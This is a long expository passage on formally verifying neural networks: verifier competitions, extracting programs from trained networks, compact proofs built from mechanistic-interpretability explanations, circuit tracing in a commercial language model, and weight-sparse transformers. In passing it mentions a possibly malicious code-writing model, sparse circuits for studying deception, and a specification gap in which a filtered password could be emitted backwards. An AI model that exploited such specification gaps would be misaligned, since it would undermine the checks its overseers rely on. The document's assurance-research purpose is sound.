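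The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the property being checked as on the number of parameters. The safety certificates cover every state of a system, which is feasible with at most six inputs. The photograph problems cover only slight changes to one picture at a time. The competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network change only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a form that is easier to analyse.

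Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to make such proofs easier. On six image classifiers trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems in the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. When two tools disagree, the organisers take the input from the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. They have no equally simple way to check a claimed proof, and a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

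Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the network, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an input very close to the limit may count as a violation on one system but not on another. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards to allow for this, and PyRAT, which came third in the competition, offers bounds that account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

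### When extraction adds something

If a verifier can prove the required property on the network, extracting a program first is unnecessary. Extraction is more useful when the property involves many steps. The competition tests single answers from a network, and Sasaki and colleagues describe a companion contest, ARCH-COMP, for networks that control a system over time. To check such a network directly over 100 steps, a verifier must analyse it 100 times, and the approximation errors can build up. If the difference between the program and the network has a proven bound, an engineer can instead analyse the simple program plus an error allowance, as in the drifting-machine example, and reuse the bound for the next specification.

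Recurrent networks present a similar difficulty. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, note that approximation errors accumulate as the network reads a sequence, and reduce them by splitting cases only at the most influential steps. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for a statement that stays true from step to step, which reduces the problem to verifying a network without loops. According to Khmelnitsky and colleagues, that method still needs a time limit for the property. A property of an extracted automaton can be proved without a time limit, but the proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the two agree on strings of every length.

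An engineer who has extracted a program can use it in four ways:

| Route | What someone must prove | What this guarantees | System covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the network, as with VIPER's trees or the adder checked in Dafny | The program meets the specification | The specification holds on every input it covers; for a controller, only as far as the model of its surroundings is right | The program alone |
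| Bound the difference | The program meets the specification with margin ε, and the network stays within ε of it throughout a region | The network meets the specification throughout that region | The original network |
| Guard the network at run time | The program keeps the system inside a safe region, and the guard blocks any action that would leave it | The system stays safe whatever the network proposes, as far as the model of its surroundings is right | The network together with its guard |
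| Guide a proof about the network | A bound derived from the network's own weights, with the program suggesting how to organise the proof | The bound holds even if the program is a poor explanation, though it may then be too loose to be useful | The original network |

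## Using an explanation of the network to shorten a proof about it

An explanation of how a network works can also guide a proof about the network itself. Running a network on every input proves exactly how often it is right, but this takes too long once there are many possible inputs. Someone who knows how the network works may be able to cover many inputs with one calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tested it on transformers small enough to check on every input.

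### Finding the largest of four numbers

The transformers have one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. They read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5 per cent of the inputs. On average, they give the correct answer for 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

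They all work in much the same way. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 12, 41, 40, 20, the head gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 41, 23 per cent to 40 and almost none to the others, so 41 gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences contain only such small numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

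### A bound that survives a wrong explanation

Each proof has two parts:

1. A computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number b.
2. A mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues write the argument once but rerun the computation for each network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

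The explanation only suggests which computation is likely to return a high number. Because the argument holds for all possible weights, a wrong explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee. It leads to a low b, perhaps zero, which is true but useless. (Researchers call such a bound vacuous.)

The drawback of this safety is that a proof of a lower bound must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the copying mechanism gives the correct answer a lead of 7 over a wrong one. If the unexplained parts of the network could change that lead by 8, the proof would have to count the network's answer as wrong, even if those parts increase the lead. Causal scrubbing tests typical behaviour instead.

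### Where the savings come from

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing the computation: brute force, a "cubic" method and 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" one. The names describe how the work grows with the size of the vocabulary, here 64. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Method | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
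| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main patterns | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic method needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, mostly because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, a sequence might have 50 as its largest number, 20 as its last, and 10 and 30 in the other two places. The head computes a weighted average, so each number contributes a separate term to the lead of 50 over any wrong answer. (The average also involves dividing by the total attention, but that cannot change which answer is ahead.) If we ignore the order of the numbers, the sum of these terms is exactly halfway between the sum with two 10s and the sum with two 30s. So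 if the network is right in both of those cases, it is right in the mixed case too.

The method assumes the least favourable order for each of the 87,360 combinations of a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number. It also calculates the effect of each part of the network once and stores the results in tables for reuse.

The proof leaves about 787,000 sequences uncertified, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. But the proof checks groups of inputs separately, so one can tell which inputs it covers.

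A sub-cubic method can't check every combination of three numbers, so it treats all third numbers at least some distance below the largest as a single case. For that case, it combines the most attention any of them could receive with the most harmful output any of them could produce. The explanation indicates how large the distance has to be. Typically, copying gives the largest number a lead of at least 7, while attending to another number can favour a wrong answer by up to 43. Attention relative to the largest number shrinks by a factor of 3.4 for each step below it, so the 43 falls to about 13 one step below, 4 two steps below and 1 three steps below.

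The proof counts a sequence as wrong if it contains a number too close to the largest one. Doing this for every sequence with a number one, two or three below the largest would by itself lower the bound by 17.5 percentage points.

The method also has to bound some parts of the network separately, which can combine worst cases that never occur together, as in Thrun's interval analysis. If one part adds y to a score and another subtracts it, with y between 0 and 10, separate bounds allow a total of −10, although the real total is always 0. The averaging trick moves the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the lowest values, so the two effects cancel. In the table, this trick doubles the accuracy proved without noticeably more work.

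The proofs in the last two rows use the explanation more fully. The head's attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. The rows of this table are nearly identical, because larger numbers receive more attention whatever the last number is. One pattern describes almost the whole table, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next. Working with a few patterns and a bound on the remainder should save effort with a large vocabulary, but it saves nothing with only 64 numbers. Gross and colleagues found no similar shortcut for the table that describes copying, which they link to not understanding how the network's matrices produce that table.

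Proof methods that rely more on the explanation prove weaker bounds on accuracy, because they also compress the network more. But among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that the explanation fitted better because their attention tables were closer to a single pattern.

Brute force is feasible for four numbers, so the shorter proofs are only needed for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic method takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent. All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the effect of rounding to later work.

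### Group operations and modular addition

Two follow-up studies applied the approach to networks with a layer of ReLU units. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to return the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier studies had given contradictory explanations of such networks.

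According to Wu and colleagues, the hidden units together make the score of a candidate answer z depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x and y are the two inputs and x⁻¹ means undoing x. This combination describes how z differs from the correct answer, and it leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. The correct answer should therefore lead by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run is enough to measure that margin.

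Real networks only approximate this, so the proof takes four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Run the idealised network once to find the correct answer's lead.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

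This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. Most bounds were close to either 100 per cent or zero, and the average was 50.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds didn't fit the explanation. Some lacked the units for certain terms of the calculation. In others, a vector that should have stayed constant throughout the calculation varied.

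A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the explanation into a calculation. One of the older explanations, which groups the rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues still think it describes the individual units correctly, but it doesn't explain how the units combine. They also repeated the earlier study's interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right. The effects were in the same direction as before, so those interventions could not have revealed the error.

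Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the ReLU layer, but had established what the layer does only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a fixed frequency k,

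∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each hidden unit has its own angle φ and supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the usual way of estimating an area.

The explanation lets Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without running any inputs. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so each narrow rectangle has only a small error. If 100 units had evenly spaced angles, their total error would be at most about 0.2, compared with a peak of 0.67, and doubling the number of units would halve the error. The real angles are less evenly spaced, but Yip and colleagues can read them from the weights and add up the errors. They report useful bounds on the layer's output for all inputs, computed in time that grows linearly with the number of parameters.

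Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four ways of explaining networks. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many qualities of a good explanation at once. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.

### Small errors that add up

In all these networks, the data pass through only one layer of attention or ReLU units. The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise, and they had no explanation of how the four remainders combine. They regard this as the main obstacle, and it arises even in networks this simple. A proof can multiply the remainders out, which gives the exact answer but takes the time that the proof was meant to save, or it can assume that they combine in the worst possible way.

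The table below shows several limits on how much the remainder could change the difference between two attention scores. The last column compares each limit with the difference between the scores of neighbouring numbers, such as 40 and 41, which is about 7.

| How the limit is obtained | Limit | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
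| Multiply the largest stretching factors (singular values) of the four | 43 | 6 |
| Assume the worst at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error could never make the head prefer 40 to 41. With a limit of 14 steps, however, the proof must allow for a head that prefers 30 to 41. The last row of the earlier table uses this limit, and the accuracy proved there falls to 31.6 per cent. A limit of 390 steps is six times the range from 0 to 63.

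With more layers, the problem gets worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof for a network of any depth from a crosscoder, a tool trained to describe the activations at many layers as sums of a few features. The aim is to automate the work, since researchers have so far had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. The error at each layer obeys

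error ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and over 10,000 after twenty. The real error may stay small throughout, because layers rarely enlarge every error as much as they could and errors partly cancel. But the proof can use this only if someone can show why it happens.

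Part of the new error arises because features interact in ReLU units. If two features contribute 3 and −2 to a unit, its output is 1, but applying the ReLU to each separately and adding the results gives 3. The proposed proof keeps the strongest feature at each unit and treats the others as error. In the crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 80 per cent but increased its error in reconstructing the activations by 20 per cent. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

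### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors fail to build up, just as there is no particular reason a long series of coin tosses comes out roughly even. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs in such cases with heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are not.

The worst-case total of a network's unexplained terms can be much larger than their typical total. Suppose there are 100 such terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. In the worst case, they add up to 1. If they are independent and both signs are equally likely, their total is typically around 0.1, and the chance that it reaches 0.5 is about three in ten million.

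We can use the same assumption to predict a network's average output without running it. For example, a ReLU unit might add up 100 inputs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability and each with weight 0.1. If the inputs are independent, their sum roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the unit's average output is about 0.399. The exact value is 0.398. But if all 100 inputs are always equal, the sum is either 10 or −10, and the average output is 5, even though each input has the same distribution as before. The purpose of an explanation is to find such links between inputs, which we can then use to correct the estimate.

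*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to whole networks. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, which also funded Gross and colleagues' project. It cites Christiano and colleagues, who asked in 2022 whether a general method of this sort exists, and Neyman and colleagues, who conjectured in 2025 that reasoning from a network's structure can match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour. The paper's method estimates the average loss of wide MLPs without running them on samples, and needs substantially less computation than sampling for the same precision. According to the paper, the benefit should be greatest when rare events dominate the loss. That would matter for safety, since random tests easily miss rare failures.

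However, an estimate does not rule anything out. If the explanation misses a link between two parts of the network, the estimate can be wrong, and the calculation may not reveal the mistake. In a compact proof, the same omission would only weaken the bound. An estimated failure rate also assumes a particular distribution of inputs, so, like a fidelity score, it offers little protection against an attacker. The networks in the 2026 paper are untrained, and their random weights make independence a reasonable assumption, but training creates the kind of links that an estimate would have to take into account.

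## Whether extraction can reach large language models

The compact proofs in the previous section cover networks with a single layer of attention or ReLU units, while a large language model has dozens of layers and billions of weights. The most ambitious proposal for extraction, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), nevertheless concerns the most powerful AI systems. It argues that they should run only as "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

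They still want networks to do the learning, because training can improve a network's weights in many small steps, whereas a search through programs has to try discrete alternatives one by one. They argue that this advantage ends once training is over, and that ordinary code for the same computation should then perform as well as the network.

### From a learned network to verified code

The plan has five steps:

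1. Train a network until it can do the task.
2. Write a specification. People should keep control of this step, with help from AI.
3. Turn what the network has learned into code. Either the model writes the code itself, or a second AI system extracts it from the weights.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.
5. Run the code on hardware that refuses any program without such a proof.

Only the training step clearly works at the scale of today's language models. The binary adder that MIPS extracted from a small recurrent network went through the first four steps, but people translated the program into Dafny by hand, and addition was easy to specify. Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues call that work a "modest first step" towards automatic extraction. Tegmark and Omohundro list the hardware among the unsolved problems.

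Because the extracted program runs in place of the network, a proof about the program holds even if it reproduces the network's behavior inaccurately. But a verified program that lost most of a language model's abilities would be a poor substitute for the model.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to AI that people can control. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate the property, and a capable adversary may find it. This argument holds only if proofs can be any length, so a system can be safe even if nobody is able to prove it. For example, brute force would give the exact accuracy of the networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, but nobody could finish the computation.

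The wider research programme called "guaranteed safe AI" aims to prove that a system is safe, given a specification and a model of the world. The programme needs extraction only where the system is a learned network that verifiers cannot handle directly.

### Tracing single answers

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* compares recent work on circuits in language models with the early extraction of automata from recurrent networks. However, an automaton covers every string, while the best-known method for large language models explains one answer at a time.

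In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for a model's MLP layers that uses millions of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. The researchers leave the attention heads unchanged. For a given prompt, they draw an "attribution graph" showing how the active features affect one another and the next token.

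Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". One could write the mechanism as

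```
state  = state_containing(city)
answer = capital_of(state)
```

But the graph resembles a record of one run of this program rather than the program itself. It supports the two lines for Dallas but does not show that the model treats every other city the same way. Even for Dallas, the model also used a shortcut that bypasses the state.

The replacement is far from exact. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original model was more than 80 per cent confident. They also left out prompts it got wrong.

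To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement's values differ from the model's and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the model's output, but only because the corrections supply whatever the features miss. When they altered a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in the corrected version and the real model (cosine similarity about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The differences grew over further layers, much like the accumulated error that weakens compact proofs.

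Fixing the attention patterns also hides some of the most important steps. In one example, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because that name appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that position. The missing step is the induction mechanism, which a D-RASP program expresses in one line. In another case, the model refused a scrambled request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

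Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Sparse networks and lists of rules

Another approach is to train language models that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

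For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set standard when they froze all other units at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary networks with the same overall performance. Disabling the circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The researchers read three circuits by hand, at about a day's work each. The circuit for closing a string needs only nine connections. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the place where the string ends. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Simplified, it amounts to

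```
depth  = (number of "[" so far) / (number of tokens so far)
answer = "]]" if depth > threshold, otherwise "]"
```

This program has a fault because the head averages instead of counting. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the program correctly outputs "]]". Among 20 tokens, they give 0.1, and it wrongly outputs "]". Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and both the complete network and ordinary networks of similar ability made it.

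Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect them to match the best language models. As a possible workaround, they trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary network with four layers, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse network and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon.

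A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

The results that look most like classical rule extraction come from GPT-2 small, an ordinary network with about 124 million parameters. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for when features in the output of attention heads become active. One feature becomes active when "If" appeared earlier and the current word is "then". Other rules contain exceptions. For example, a feature for the end of web addresses responds to "://" followed later by "com", but much less if "twitter" appears in the text. A third type of rule depends on how often a word occurs.

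A set of about 100 if-then rules describes most features well, although the match is worse in higher layers. The test compared the texts on which a feature was most active with texts on which it was inactive, so it left out borderline cases. Exceptions also matter, because 5 to 25 per cent of the texts that matched a pattern also contained something that suppressed the response. The study sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads. At 100 rules per feature, describing this sample would take about 1.4 million rules, without covering the MLP layers.

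Two further studies measure how well replacements of the Circuit Tracing type match other models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training them, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses them to study how language models handle stored information. The table puts their scores beside the earlier results:

| Model | Behaviour covered | Measured faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
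| 18-layer research model | Next token, with attention unexplained | Same token on 50% of selected prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Useful graphs for about 25% of prompts tried | Interventions on individual cases |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Single prompts | Replacement score of about 0.8 |
| Models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | 50 prompts for each stage of the memory task | Same token in 98.7% of cases for the smallest model |
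| Weight-sparse transformers | 20 two-choice tasks | Circuits alone reach the set standard |
| GPT-2 small | 100 features per attention head | Rules predict most features well, less so in higher layers |

These figures are not comparable. The 98.7 per cent agreement comes from prompts for one kind of task, while the 50 per cent comes from varied text without the easy cases. A replacement score of 0.8 measures how much of the influence on an answer researchers can trace through features back to the prompt, rather than a rate of agreement. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at each step, three steps leave 51 per cent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats this score as a measure of how well features reconstruct a model's activations. It argues that a replacement should instead explain behaviour on its own and respond to changes as the original does. None of the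 scores comes with a bound that holds for every input.

### Asking a language model for the code

One can also ask a language model to write a program for a task instead of extracting one from its weights. In *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, Dávila Quintero gave Claude Sonnet 4 four examples of messages that someone had read or skipped. Claude returned two rules, one to skip long messages and one to read short ones. A logic engine can apply these rules without the language model, but they describe the four messages, not what is in Claude's weights. Dávila Quintero accepts this because the aim is correct knowledge about a subject, even if the network itself would answer differently. In another experiment, the test cases that DeepSeek V3 wrote for a logic program about Australian tax law needed corrections before they would run.

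*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) tries to describe how a person or a model reached an answer. It uses ARC puzzles, which require the solver to infer a rule from grids of coloured squares. A language model takes a correct program for a puzzle and edits it into one that might explain a particular wrong answer. But one answer can fit several programs. If the right answer for 3 is 6 and somebody answers 9, they may have tripled the number or squared it.

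For safety, it may not matter how the code was written. Suppose a language model writes a function that sorts a list, and Dafny proves that the result is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. The function is then correct even if the model is unreliable or malicious. (The second condition is needed because a function that always returns an empty list meets the first.) The proof covers only this function. The model's next function may be wrong, and so may its answer if a user asks it to sort a list directly.

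Tegmark and Omohundro think that AI will eventually write such proofs as well as the code. A proof can be easy to check even if it is hard to find. A complete checker for Metamath, a library of formal mathematics, takes 300 lines of Python, so people could let AI write everything except the checker. They cite AI systems that proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Those figures are old and concern mathematics, not large programs. Language models still sometimes wrote incorrect code in 2023, and Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that code verification was not yet fully automated. People had verified whole operating-system kernels, such as seL4, but only with enormous effort.

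Testing is the more common check on machine-written code. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies AI agents that explore unfamiliar puzzle games. Some of them must write their theory of the game as a Python program, which they can run and test. Passing such tests shows only that the theory fits the moves tried so far.

### Knowledge that may have no short program

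A program can be much shorter than a network only if what the network has learned follows a pattern. Addition does, but no rule derives "Canberra" from "Australia". Patterns that allow much shorter programs are also rare. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter, because there are too few programs that short. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

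For plain facts, a partial solution is to store them in a database and verify the code that uses it. One can prove that the program returns only what the database contains, but not that the contents are correct. This approach helps less with skills such as judging whether a joke is offensive, which may depend on many weak clues.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that nobody can read a scientist's brain either, yet scientists express what they know about falling objects as formulas. This shows that some knowledge can move from a black box into code. However, people also recognise faces without being able to say how. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a model able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be at least as intelligent as a human, and by then it could be too late to make it safe.

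An exact program could also be as unreadable as the weights, as the 16-million-line D-RASP program for a four-layer transformer suggests. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people don't need to read the program, because a machine checks the proof and people only need to understand the specification. But the proof still has to be found, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect to do this by dividing programs into small functions, which is not possible if the program is tangled. Division makes the search much smaller. A proof with 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible combinations, while two separate proofs with 20 choices each have about two million in total.

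### Specifications and models of the world

Nobody has a formal specification of "harmless" or "honest". Simple substitutes leave gaps. For example, a system proven never to output a certain password might still output it backwards. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that can be stated precisely, such as that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That would be valuable, but it postpones the requirements that matter most for a system that converses and gives advice.

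Proofs about the physical world also need a model of that world. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only certified programs, and laboratory machines that make only DNA that someone has proved safe. A chip can check a program's certificate by computation, but proving that a piece of DNA is safe would require an accurate model of its effects on living things.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. He notes that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physical theory changes. Ordinary modelling errors, as in the cart-pole proofs, are a more immediate problem. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding the error of approximate models as a key challenge. Even without such bounds, a proof about the code narrows the search for faults, since any remaining failure must come from the specification,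 the model of the world or the equipment.

### Programs for single tasks

Extraction could still be useful if it covered only selected tasks. MIPS and D-RASP have produced complete programs for single tasks, though from small networks trained for those tasks. The bracket circuit is better evidence that this could work for language models, because the network had learned to predict Python code in general and the extracted mechanism revealed a fault that also affected ordinary networks.

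Replacing the network is a less convincing reason to extract such programs, because a programmer can match quotation marks or count brackets with a few lines of code, without training a network first. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse counterparts of large models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to provide evidence for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use).

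A proof about even one task would have to account for the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to other parts of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are confident about the mechanism on their test examples, but some of the circuit's units also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. A proof that the model always closes strings correctly would have to show that the other 32 connections can never change the answer.
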